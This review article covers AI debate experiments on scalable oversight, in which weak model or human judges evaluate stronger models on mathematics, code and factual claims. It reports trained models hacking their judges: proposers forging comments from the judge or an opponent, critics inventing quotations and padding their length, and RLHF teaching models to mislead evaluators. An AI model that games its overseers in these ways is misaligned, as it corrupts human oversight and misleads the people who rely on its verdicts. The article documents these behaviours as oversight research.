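Elasky and colleagues began with pilot debates in which Qwen3.5-122B argued and Qwen3.5-35B judged. Their May paper prints excerpts from two of these debates and gives no scores. In one, the debaters consider how many pieces of candy a group of 25 students needs. The proposer takes the worst case to be 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300. The critic checks the arithmetic and agrees that the derivation is sound. The sum is correct, but 300 isn't the official answer, and the critic never questions how the proposer interpreted the puzzle.

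By June the team had run the full comparison with three pairings of models. *When does debate help a weak judge* pools problems from OlymMATH-Hard, UCMO and IMO-AnswerBench. As in the code experiments, the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the "answer only" column, the judge read the proposer's worked solution but no further speeches. The scores are macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
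|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points with the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 points with gpt-oss. The team counts the 3.4-point gap for the smaller Qwen pair as no effect. Debate had made no significant difference to the gpt-oss judge on code, so the benefit to a judge seems to depend on the subject as well as the model.

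These gains look much smaller against the answer-only column. Every judge did worse after hearing the consultant defend the solution than after reading the solution alone. The researchers read the transcripts and found that consultancy led judges to agree with wrong answers far more often than debate or the solution alone did. The harm from consultancy accounts for all of debate's lead over it for gpt-oss, and about two thirds for the larger Qwen pair. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with a debate than with the solution alone, by 4.9 points.

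The differences are also smaller in plain accuracy. Debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, 5.0 for gpt-oss and a non-significant 1.5 for the smaller Qwen pair. Macro-F1 can change much more than accuracy when a judge accepts nearly everything. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge rejects 14 of the 200 wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. If a critic gets the judge to reject 42 wrong ones and 16 right ones, accuracy rises by 2 points and macro-F1 by about 10. Catching three times as many wrong answers is a real improvement, but the judge would still accept 158 of the 200.

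### What a final answer leaves out

Competition problems are convenient because each has a short final answer that a program can compare with a key, so an experimenter can mark many thousands of attempts at almost no cost and without reading them. Lucky guesses are also rare when the answer could be any of a thousand whole numbers.

A proof has no final number to check against an answer key, so a grader has to judge its steps. Checking only the final answer can also miss invalid reasoning, as when a schoolchild simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes.

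This matters especially for debate, because in theory a judge can settle a long dispute by checking one disputed step. If a critic objects to crossing out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, the judge can immediately confirm that the step is invalid, but must still do the division to check the answer. Kenton and colleagues, who told their judge to rule only on the final answer, acknowledge that this makes the judge's task much harder than finding a faulty step and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. Final-answer marking may therefore understate how much a critic could help with proofs, and it can't show how well the critic checks them.

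### One proposer and one judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters of RLHF with a judge model. The model in training attempts a problem several times, the judge scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can use RLAIF on problems that have no answer key.

Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hard problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.55. If the model learns enough mathematics to solve 40%, its reward rises to 0.60. If it instead learns a confident tone that gets 85% of its wrong answers accepted, its reward rises to about 0.87, though it solves no more problems. Training doesn't distinguish between these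 two ways of earning reward, and the tone is probably easier to learn because it works on every problem.

RLAIF is the training counterpart of open consultancy, except that the judge asks no questions and the proposer gives no separate speech defending its answer. The answer-only condition is therefore the closest match to RLAIF, and it was a harder baseline to beat than consultancy on Elasky and colleagues' mathematics problems. But training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so the proposer can gradually learn to write solutions that argue for its answer, as a consultant's speech does.

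Earlier training experiments, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had used reading comprehension with assigned answers. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used prover-verifier games. Elasky and colleagues write that this work repeatedly trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. They say it aimed more for legible reasoning, which can still be wrong, than for true conclusions.

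### Adding a critic to the training

Kenton and colleagues started from a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They used half for training and half for validation.

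1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in a marked final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and says whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is r, the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

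The RLAIF baseline leaves out the critic. In a third condition, the answer key replaces the judge, which shows roughly how far training could get with perfect marking. The researchers used the key to measure accuracy in all three conditions, but they used it to give rewards only in the third.

A single model played both proposer and critic under different instructions, so each update to its weights affected both roles. For each problem, the training program picked one role at random to train. To train the proposer, it sampled several solutions and followed each with a critique and a verdict. To train the critic, it sampled several critiques of a single solution. The model could then learn which of several alternatives did better from the same starting point.

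The set-up is meant to resemble a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so the judge became the weaker of the two only during training.

### How much accuracy did debate add?

| Training | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Training runs |
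|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.30% | 1 |

Debate's peak was 2.11 points above the baseline's peak, and the answer key's peak was 4.67 points above the baseline's. Debate therefore recovered about 45% (2.11/4.67) of what the baseline lost by relying on a fallible judge.

The percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with the answer key. It would be 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

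The model started below 66.7%, so at its peak even the baseline, a weak judge working alone, achieved more than half of the improvement that the answer key made possible. Debate raised this to more than three quarters.

With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its highest value. The researchers found each peak using the answer key, and a developer training on problems without one wouldn't know when to stop. For such a developer, being able to train past the peak without losing much accuracy matters more than two points of peak accuracy. Debate reached its peak more slowly, however. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

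Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall over time in the judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. MCC fell steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer under debate. An improving proposer can also lower MCC, because MCC depends on the share of answers that are right, but this effect is too small to explain the fall. For a judge who accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, MCC drops only from 0.40 to 0.38 as the share of right answers rises from two thirds to three quarters.

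### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent into its solutions. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

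Part of this may be due to the experiment's setup. The baseline judge's instructions still described a debate between two named participants, although only one took part. This may have made the judge more likely to accept a forged remark from the missing opponent. Debate's advantage might be smaller against a baseline whose judge was told that it was reading a single solution.

With a critic present, the proposer didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept checking the solution step by step. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, which won it a few votes but seldom a majority.

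The critic's instructions made little difference by the end of training. One version described the critic as an honest broker who should confirm correct solutions, and another told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. The honest broker often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and both versions ended up writing the same kind of critique. The critic earns more reward when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so training discouraged it from conceding.

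In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Apparently, the proposer could earn reward more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency a model has learned.

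### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe the longer text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

If the critic always wins, the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike. Every solution then earns a reward near zero, so training doesn't reward the proposer for being right. Training was stable with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and the results were similar. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy did not drop.

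Kenton and colleagues accept that the limit may cut off useful explanations. A critic can report an arithmetic slip in 50 words, but may need several paragraphs to explain a subtle error halfway through a long argument to a weaker reader. The researchers also think that debate training leads to hacking of the judge unless something restrains the players. This worries me more than anything else in the study, because someone had to notice the problem and tune the limit by hand. They could watch accuracy collapse on mathematics, but without an answer key they would have had to notice the problem from the transcripts.

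Even with the limit, the critic wrote in bold and capitals and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton regard this as hacking too, but mostly care about its effect on the proposer. After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first response and discards the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt. On this view, it is acceptable even for the critic to lie, as long as its attacks lead the proposer to write correct solutions.

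A further experiment suggests that the judge limited how much the critic could contribute. The researchers trained only the critic, on solutions from a fixed model, and used the answer key for its rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could learn to recognise wrong answers, but the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change for this to help much. Kenton and colleagues say they can't yet explain why debate stopped short of the answer key's accuracy, and this may be one reason.

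Simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. One, which resembles double consultancy, showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The proposer learned to exploit this judge faster. On reading comprehension, most of debate's gain had come from showing the judge both sides, but those sides argued for different answers. Two attempts by one model may share an error, or make it equally hard to spot. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, performance peaked lower and declined faster.

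### When rebuttals help

Earlier experiments had found that a reply to the critic helped little. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, Kenton and colleagues found that it didn't help at all. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it had little chance of solving a problem itself.

With this judge, both MCC and accuracy held up best when the proposer could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. This is the clearest evidence so far for a third speech, and it came from a judge that can't work out the answer itself, the kind debate is supposed to help.

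The speeches were poor. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer answered in capital letters and made accusations. A rebuttal may have helped here mainly because it let the proposer deny false charges. If so, it would be less necessary against a critic that made fewer false charges.

### A better proposer with a worse judge

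Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a smaller experiment from the same year. Its researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, an easier collection of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. With this judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In a version with four speeches, the critic first agreed with the solution and attacked it only in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

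A proposer can improve under a judge that is getting worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, and a judge that is usually mistaken can still reward right answers more. Suppose three quarters of the solutions are right, and the judge accepts only 10% of those and 4% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct less than a third of the time, but it accepts right answers at two and a half times the rate of wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer towards right answers. Judge accuracy, the measure in most debate experiments, is therefore an imperfect guide to what training on the verdicts will do.

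Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, and they think this is why the other researchers capped its reasoning at 768 tokens, which left it artificially weak. Kenton and colleagues' own model had room to improve both as a proposer and as a critic. The critic's advantage of speaking last can't explain the difference, because it also spoke last in their main experiment. The word limit and the stronger judge are more likely explanations. Without the word limit, their own critic took over in much the same way. The smaller experiment also reports only one training run per condition, so its figures are mainly illustrative.

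### Choosing among 50 solutions instead of training

Training runs are expensive, and each one changes many things at once. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a cheaper way to study debate, which replaces training with best-of-N selection. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the solution was right. The researchers could then calculate which solutions stronger or weaker selection would favour, without running the models again.

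Suppose the judge's score ranks a solution kth from the bottom among N. If one draws n solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of ending up with this solution is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being drawn in one draw and about an 18% chance in ten. Drawing more solutions therefore simulates training the proposer harder. The researchers applied the same method to the critic, favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's score most.

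The experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, which checks proofs by computer). On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their scores but made them less accurate, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference on any of the three sets, so an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one.

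This seems to conflict with the training experiment. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Both findings may be right. Best-of-N chooses one question at a time among solutions the model already writes, so it can't develop a trick that works on every question. In the RLAIF baseline, the proposer learned such a trick and used it in nearly every solution. Over a long training run, a proposer might also learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment mentions that best-of-N is limited to solutions the model already writes, and adds that its small sample couldn't rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

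One of the printed examples shows that the judge's score may be a poor measure of a critique's quality. A program calculates how long a random walker takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, using a formula that the proposer guessed from a single example. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6 steps. One critique also arrives at 6, calls the match accidental, and leaves the judge 59% confident in the program. The more effective critique gives the true value as 4, and the judge's confidence falls to zero. The true value is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first tip, then an average of two round trips of two steps each to reach the other. The second critique had found a case where the formula fails, but its value was also wrong, and the judge didn't notice.

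The Lean theorems come closest to real proof because every step must be valid. A critique again reduced hacking, but adding a rebuttal lowered the proposer's accuracy and made the judge more willing to accept its proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think, without any debate, worked better. The test covered only a handful of theorems, and the debaters had no private reasoning in which to check a claim before making it. A judge may also struggle to predict whether Lean will accept a proof, because that can depend on details that have little to do with mathematics, such as whether a lemma exists under the name the proposer gave it.

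## Why answers without a source text are hard to judge

In the reading-comprehension experiments, a program could confirm that a quoted sentence appeared in the hidden story, so the judge could accept the quote as real without working anything out. Mathematics, logic and code usually allow no such check. If one debater claims that a loop runs four times and the other says five, the judge must either trace the loop or decide which debater to trust.

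Judges make mistakes when they trace an argument. Suppose a judge gets any single step right 90% of the time, an argument has five steps, and one mistake leaves the judge guessing. Working alone, the judge gets all five steps right 59% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the other cases, so the judge is right about 80% of the time. Perfect debaters who narrow the dispute to one step can raise this to at most 90%, because the judge still has to decide that step.

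Trusting a debater is even riskier, because a debater can invent the rules as well as the facts. In 2024, researchers at New York University (NYU) held debates about code, judged by people who couldn't program. They point out in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* that a debater defending the wrong answer could in principle make up its own version of the programming language Python. If this version were consistent and matched what a newcomer would guess from a word like "sorted", the judge couldn't tell it was invented.

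### A flaw the judge was shown and missed

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examines 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge in its nine-task comparison, misjudged. Half were about logic puzzles from PrOntoQA and half about questions from TruthfulQA.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own logical error | 11 | 1 |
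| Poor arguing by the debater with the right answer | 1 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question | 0 | 6 |
| Judge considered only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Only outside information could settle it | 0 | 1 |

On the logic puzzles, the losing debater had often found the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use the point.

An invented example shows how that can happen. The premises are that Ivo is a dax, every dax is a wug, and every wug is not loud. Alice argues that Ivo is not loud and lists the steps. Bob argues that Ivo is loud, claiming that "every wug is not loud" means only that some wugs are quiet, and that nothing places Ivo among them. Alice replies that Bob has changed the rule, which covers every wug, including Ivo. The judge rules for Bob because Alice "never showed that Ivo is one of the quiet wugs". This repeats the mistake Alice pointed out. Even on Bob's reading,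 the premises wouldn't show that Ivo is loud.

Alice has done everything an opponent is supposed to do under the theory. The problem is that the judge can't correctly settle one small dispute, which the theory assumes a judge can do. Alice's argument is three steps long, so this isn't the problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw.

Lack of ability is a surprising explanation for the judge's difficulty, because the judge and the debaters were the same model. The debaters could reason privately before each speech while the judge had to answer immediately, but this difference probably explains little, because letting judges reason first didn't improve their accuracy in this study.

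A judge with better logic would improve on PrOntoQA but hardly at all on TruthfulQA, where half the errors came from ambiguous questions. The counts come from one judge and two tasks, neither of which is mathematics or code. They also cover only failed debates, so they don't show how often debates fail or whether judges make the same errors with a consultant.

### Position, length and model family

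Model judges also favour answers for reasons unrelated to the arguments, and the best documented of these is the order in which the answers appear. Suppose a judge ignores the debate in a fifth of cases and picks the first answer, and is right in 80% of the other cases. Its accuracy is 74% if the order is random, 84% if the right answer always comes first, and 64% if it always comes second.

This is why Khan and colleagues needed to judge each debate in both orders, while Kenton and colleagues needed only one random order. According to Kenton's team, Khan's team always put the right answer first when they used a single order. Randomising the order makes the measured accuracy fair, but position bias still lowers the accuracy of the judge in the example by six points.

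The order of speeches may matter too, although it made no significant difference in the nine-task comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because earlier research had found that taking turns could favour the second speaker.

Judges may also prefer longer answers. Kenton and colleagues limited speeches to 150 words partly for this reason, but didn't test whether the limit was needed. The critics in the later mathematics training runs exploited length until the researchers capped it.

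The evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker. Kenton and colleagues only suspect this bias, because their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 low ratings. Showing the same speeches to judges from several families would test it directly.

Debate partly protects against the last two biases. If both debaters are copies of one model and have the same word limit, neither length nor model family should favour one side. In consultancy, only one answer comes with a long defence, and a judge that favours the consultant's style may accept that answer whether it is right or wrong. Position bias, however, was stronger in debate.

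### When the debaters get stronger

A judge's weaknesses should matter more as the AIs it supervises improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by having a range of models act as judges and as debaters, in a set-up based on the nine-task comparison. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. On their scale, a judge rated 200 points above the debaters has a 76% chance of reaching the right verdict. They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two models' answers.

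On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but were no better at defeating a judge when they debated. QuALITY and PrOntoQA showed a similar pattern, while on BoolQ judging and debating ratings were both mostly flat. Engels and colleagues find the pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. They also say it is expected in an adversarial game, presumably because a stronger model argues better for both answers and the improvements cancel out.

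The pattern on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA has another, less encouraging explanation. The judge sees the whole question, so a judge that ignored the debate would produce the same pattern, because its verdicts would improve with its own ability and wouldn't depend on the debaters. QuALITY is better evidence because the judge can't read the story. Engels and colleagues had no consultancy condition, so their results don't show whether a growing gap would do more damage in consultancy than in debate.

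They also calculated how well debate would work in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. If the total gap between the weakest and strongest models is 400 points, users would prefer the strongest model's answer about ten times in eleven. At that gap, the estimated chance that every step succeeds is 51.7%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin if success means choosing the right one of two answers. The estimate comes from curves fitted to the ratings, and nobody ran such a chain. It also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

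### Non-programmers judging code

The NYU researchers wanted a much larger gap in expertise between judge and debater than two models could provide, so they used people with no programming experience as judges. They showed the judges a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output was correct. The judges could use a search engine, and they either watched two models debate or questioned an assigned consultant.

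Five people who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues took part in two small pilots. The first used HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and the second used harder problems from APPS.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Right verdicts with debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right verdicts with consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

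Consultancy did slightly better, but a difference of three verdicts could easily be chance. The main problem was consultancy's high accuracy, because the researchers wanted to imitate an AI that can exploit a person's ignorance, and these models couldn't. In one coding question, a function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in "Hello world", so the correct answer was zero. A consultant assigned to argue for one appealed to an abstract, metaphorical analysis of how sentences begin, and the judge saw through this without knowing any Python.

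Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched from arguing for the wrong answer to arguing for the right one. On harder questions, debaters arguing for the right answer also made many mistakes. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct output an average probability of 87.5% after a consultant argued against it, but only 65.6% after one argued for it. GPT-4 consultants had produced the same reversal on reading comprehension.

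Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot concerned this function, with the input f(8, 3):

```
def f(x, base):
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        ret = str(x % base) + ret
        x -= base
    return ret
```

The two answers were 22 and 222. The function subtracts the base, 3, on each pass. The values 8, 5 and 2 all leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the output is 222. The function looks like a standard base conversion, which would divide by the base instead, and 8 written in base 3 is 22. A debater defending 22 can therefore cite correct arithmetic, and only someone who traces the loop will notice that it doesn't apply.

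The write-up doesn't give the answer the researchers counted as right. If they took the expected output from an exercise on converting bases, it would have been 22, and the two "wrong" verdicts would have been correct. With ten debates per pilot, one question like this can change the result by 20 points.

The search engine didn't help much either. Judges made at most about two searches per session, and some typed in only the name of a variable. A reader commented that judges could have asked both AIs what to search for, which seems sensible.

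The researchers dropped the project, mainly because they couldn't get the models to argue competently for wrong answers. They don't consider this a negative result for debate, which is reasonable, since consultancy can't serve as a worst case if the consultant is bad at defending wrong answers. No completed study with human judges seems to have compared debate with consultancy on mathematics or code.

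### Programs that pass the obvious tests

Ordinary training can unintentionally produce the kind of convincing wrong answers that the NYU team asked for but couldn't get. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small coding model on APPS problems and had people judge its programs from before and after the training.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train on, so they first studied how their evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests supplied with the problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. The program's correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

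Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write their own tests and run the code. They approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after the model's training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the students wrote.

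For example, suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but starts its search from zero. It correctly returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, but returns 0 instead of −2 for the list −5, −2. A student who can run the program but tries only lists of positive numbers will approve it. If an opponent suggested a list of negative numbers, the student could confirm the fault in seconds. Debate should help most in cases like this, but Wen and colleagues didn't test an opponent.

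They also trained a model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments. The 35 evaluators could see the passage but had only three minutes. After training, the share of the model's wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and again its answers hardly became more accurate.

This is close to the experiment that Fabien Roger wanted for open consultancy, since the model chose its own answer and was trained to be convincing. Roger argued that such training favours the truth whenever the truth is easier to defend. Here, the training mostly made wrong answers more persuasive. But the model had only 7 billion parameters and may often not have known which answer was right, in which case it could improve only its arguments. The evaluators, unlike a consultancy judge, also couldn't question the model.

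### Unfamiliar claims about technology

People have judged factual claims through debate and consultancy without a source text. Carro and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments, including 92 in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The claims concerned ten technologies that most people know little about. One question was whether the computer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022, capable of a billion billion calculations per second, or the first petascale machine, a thousand times slower.

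Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy that had been assigned a side. Afterward, they chose again. They weren't allowed to look anything up. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
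| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

These results don't establish that debate is better than consultancy, because the two groups started ten points apart. Accuracy rose significantly with debate (p = 0.028), while the small fall with consultancy wasn't significant. But the debate group began below 50%, which gave it more room to improve. More of its members held a false general belief about the technology, such as that exascale computers don't exist yet (49%, compared with 40% in the consultancy group). The final accuracies differ by nine points, which isn't statistically significant in a simple test (p is about 0.25).

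Comparing people who started from the same position is fairer. Among those who were wrong at first, 35% changed to the right answer after a debate and 41% after a consultancy, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Among those who were right at first, 11% changed to the wrong answer after a debate and 44% after a consultancy, so debate's advantage came from misleading fewer people. If half of each group had been right at the start, the same rates would have produced final accuracies of 62% and 49%. That gap of 14 points barely exceeds its margin of error of about 13 points, so allowing for the different starting points strengthens the case for debate only slightly.

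People in the consultancy group seem to have mostly believed the consultant. Someone who always believes an assigned consultant would change their answer about half the time, whether they began right or wrong, and the actual rates were 44% and 41% respectively. The consultancy group's confidence also rose more than the debate group's, although its accuracy didn't improve.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same claims. Most of the larger ones already knew most of the answers, with starting accuracies of about 85% or higher. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell significantly with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and its fall with debate, from 85.3% to 78.9%, was just short of significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge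 lacks.

They also told models to hold a true or a false general belief about each technology. When Claude Sonnet 4 held the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. When it held the true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91% to 93%, while consultancy lowered it from 92% to 75%. A debate always contains an argument for what the judge already believes, and this judge seems to have chosen that side. Not every model did, and the instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the judge both to keep its assigned view and to abandon it for good reasons.

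Rahman and colleagues (2025) earlier studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people tend to have stronger opinions. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy in that study too, though people gained less from debate and were more accurate to begin with. Model judges with human-like personas were more accurate than the human judges.

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects because weaker opinions might be easier to change, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this. Both studies concern facts that a person could normally look up. Neither required judges to follow a long chain of reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about mathematics and code.

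### Training, tools and more judges

Training on debates made judges more accurate on reading comprehension, but researchers haven't tested this training on the closed tasks. Training a judge in logic should prevent some of the PrOntoQA errors, but a judge needs debate less as it gets better at the task itself.

Kenton and colleagues propose tools such as code execution but didn't test them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students could run programs and were still misled, and the NYU judges hardly used their search engine. Both groups had a tool but often didn't know what to check. A tool is more promising when combined with an opponent who proposes what to check, especially for work where a judge can test individual claims but not the whole. None of these studies let a debate judge run code.

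Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and taking each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than from voting. If three judges make independent errors and each is right 58% of the time, their majority is right about 62% of the time, so voting adds only about four points. If each is right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

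Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share, and copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, the results were not significantly better after a debate than before it, and seven copies did no better than three.

Discussion didn't improve the accuracy of human judges, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement through discussion, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In those panels, 54% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

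Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from several models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different personas, so the mix of models or the mix of personas could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues didn't try voting with mixed panels, which would be the obvious next test because different models are less likely to make the same mistake.
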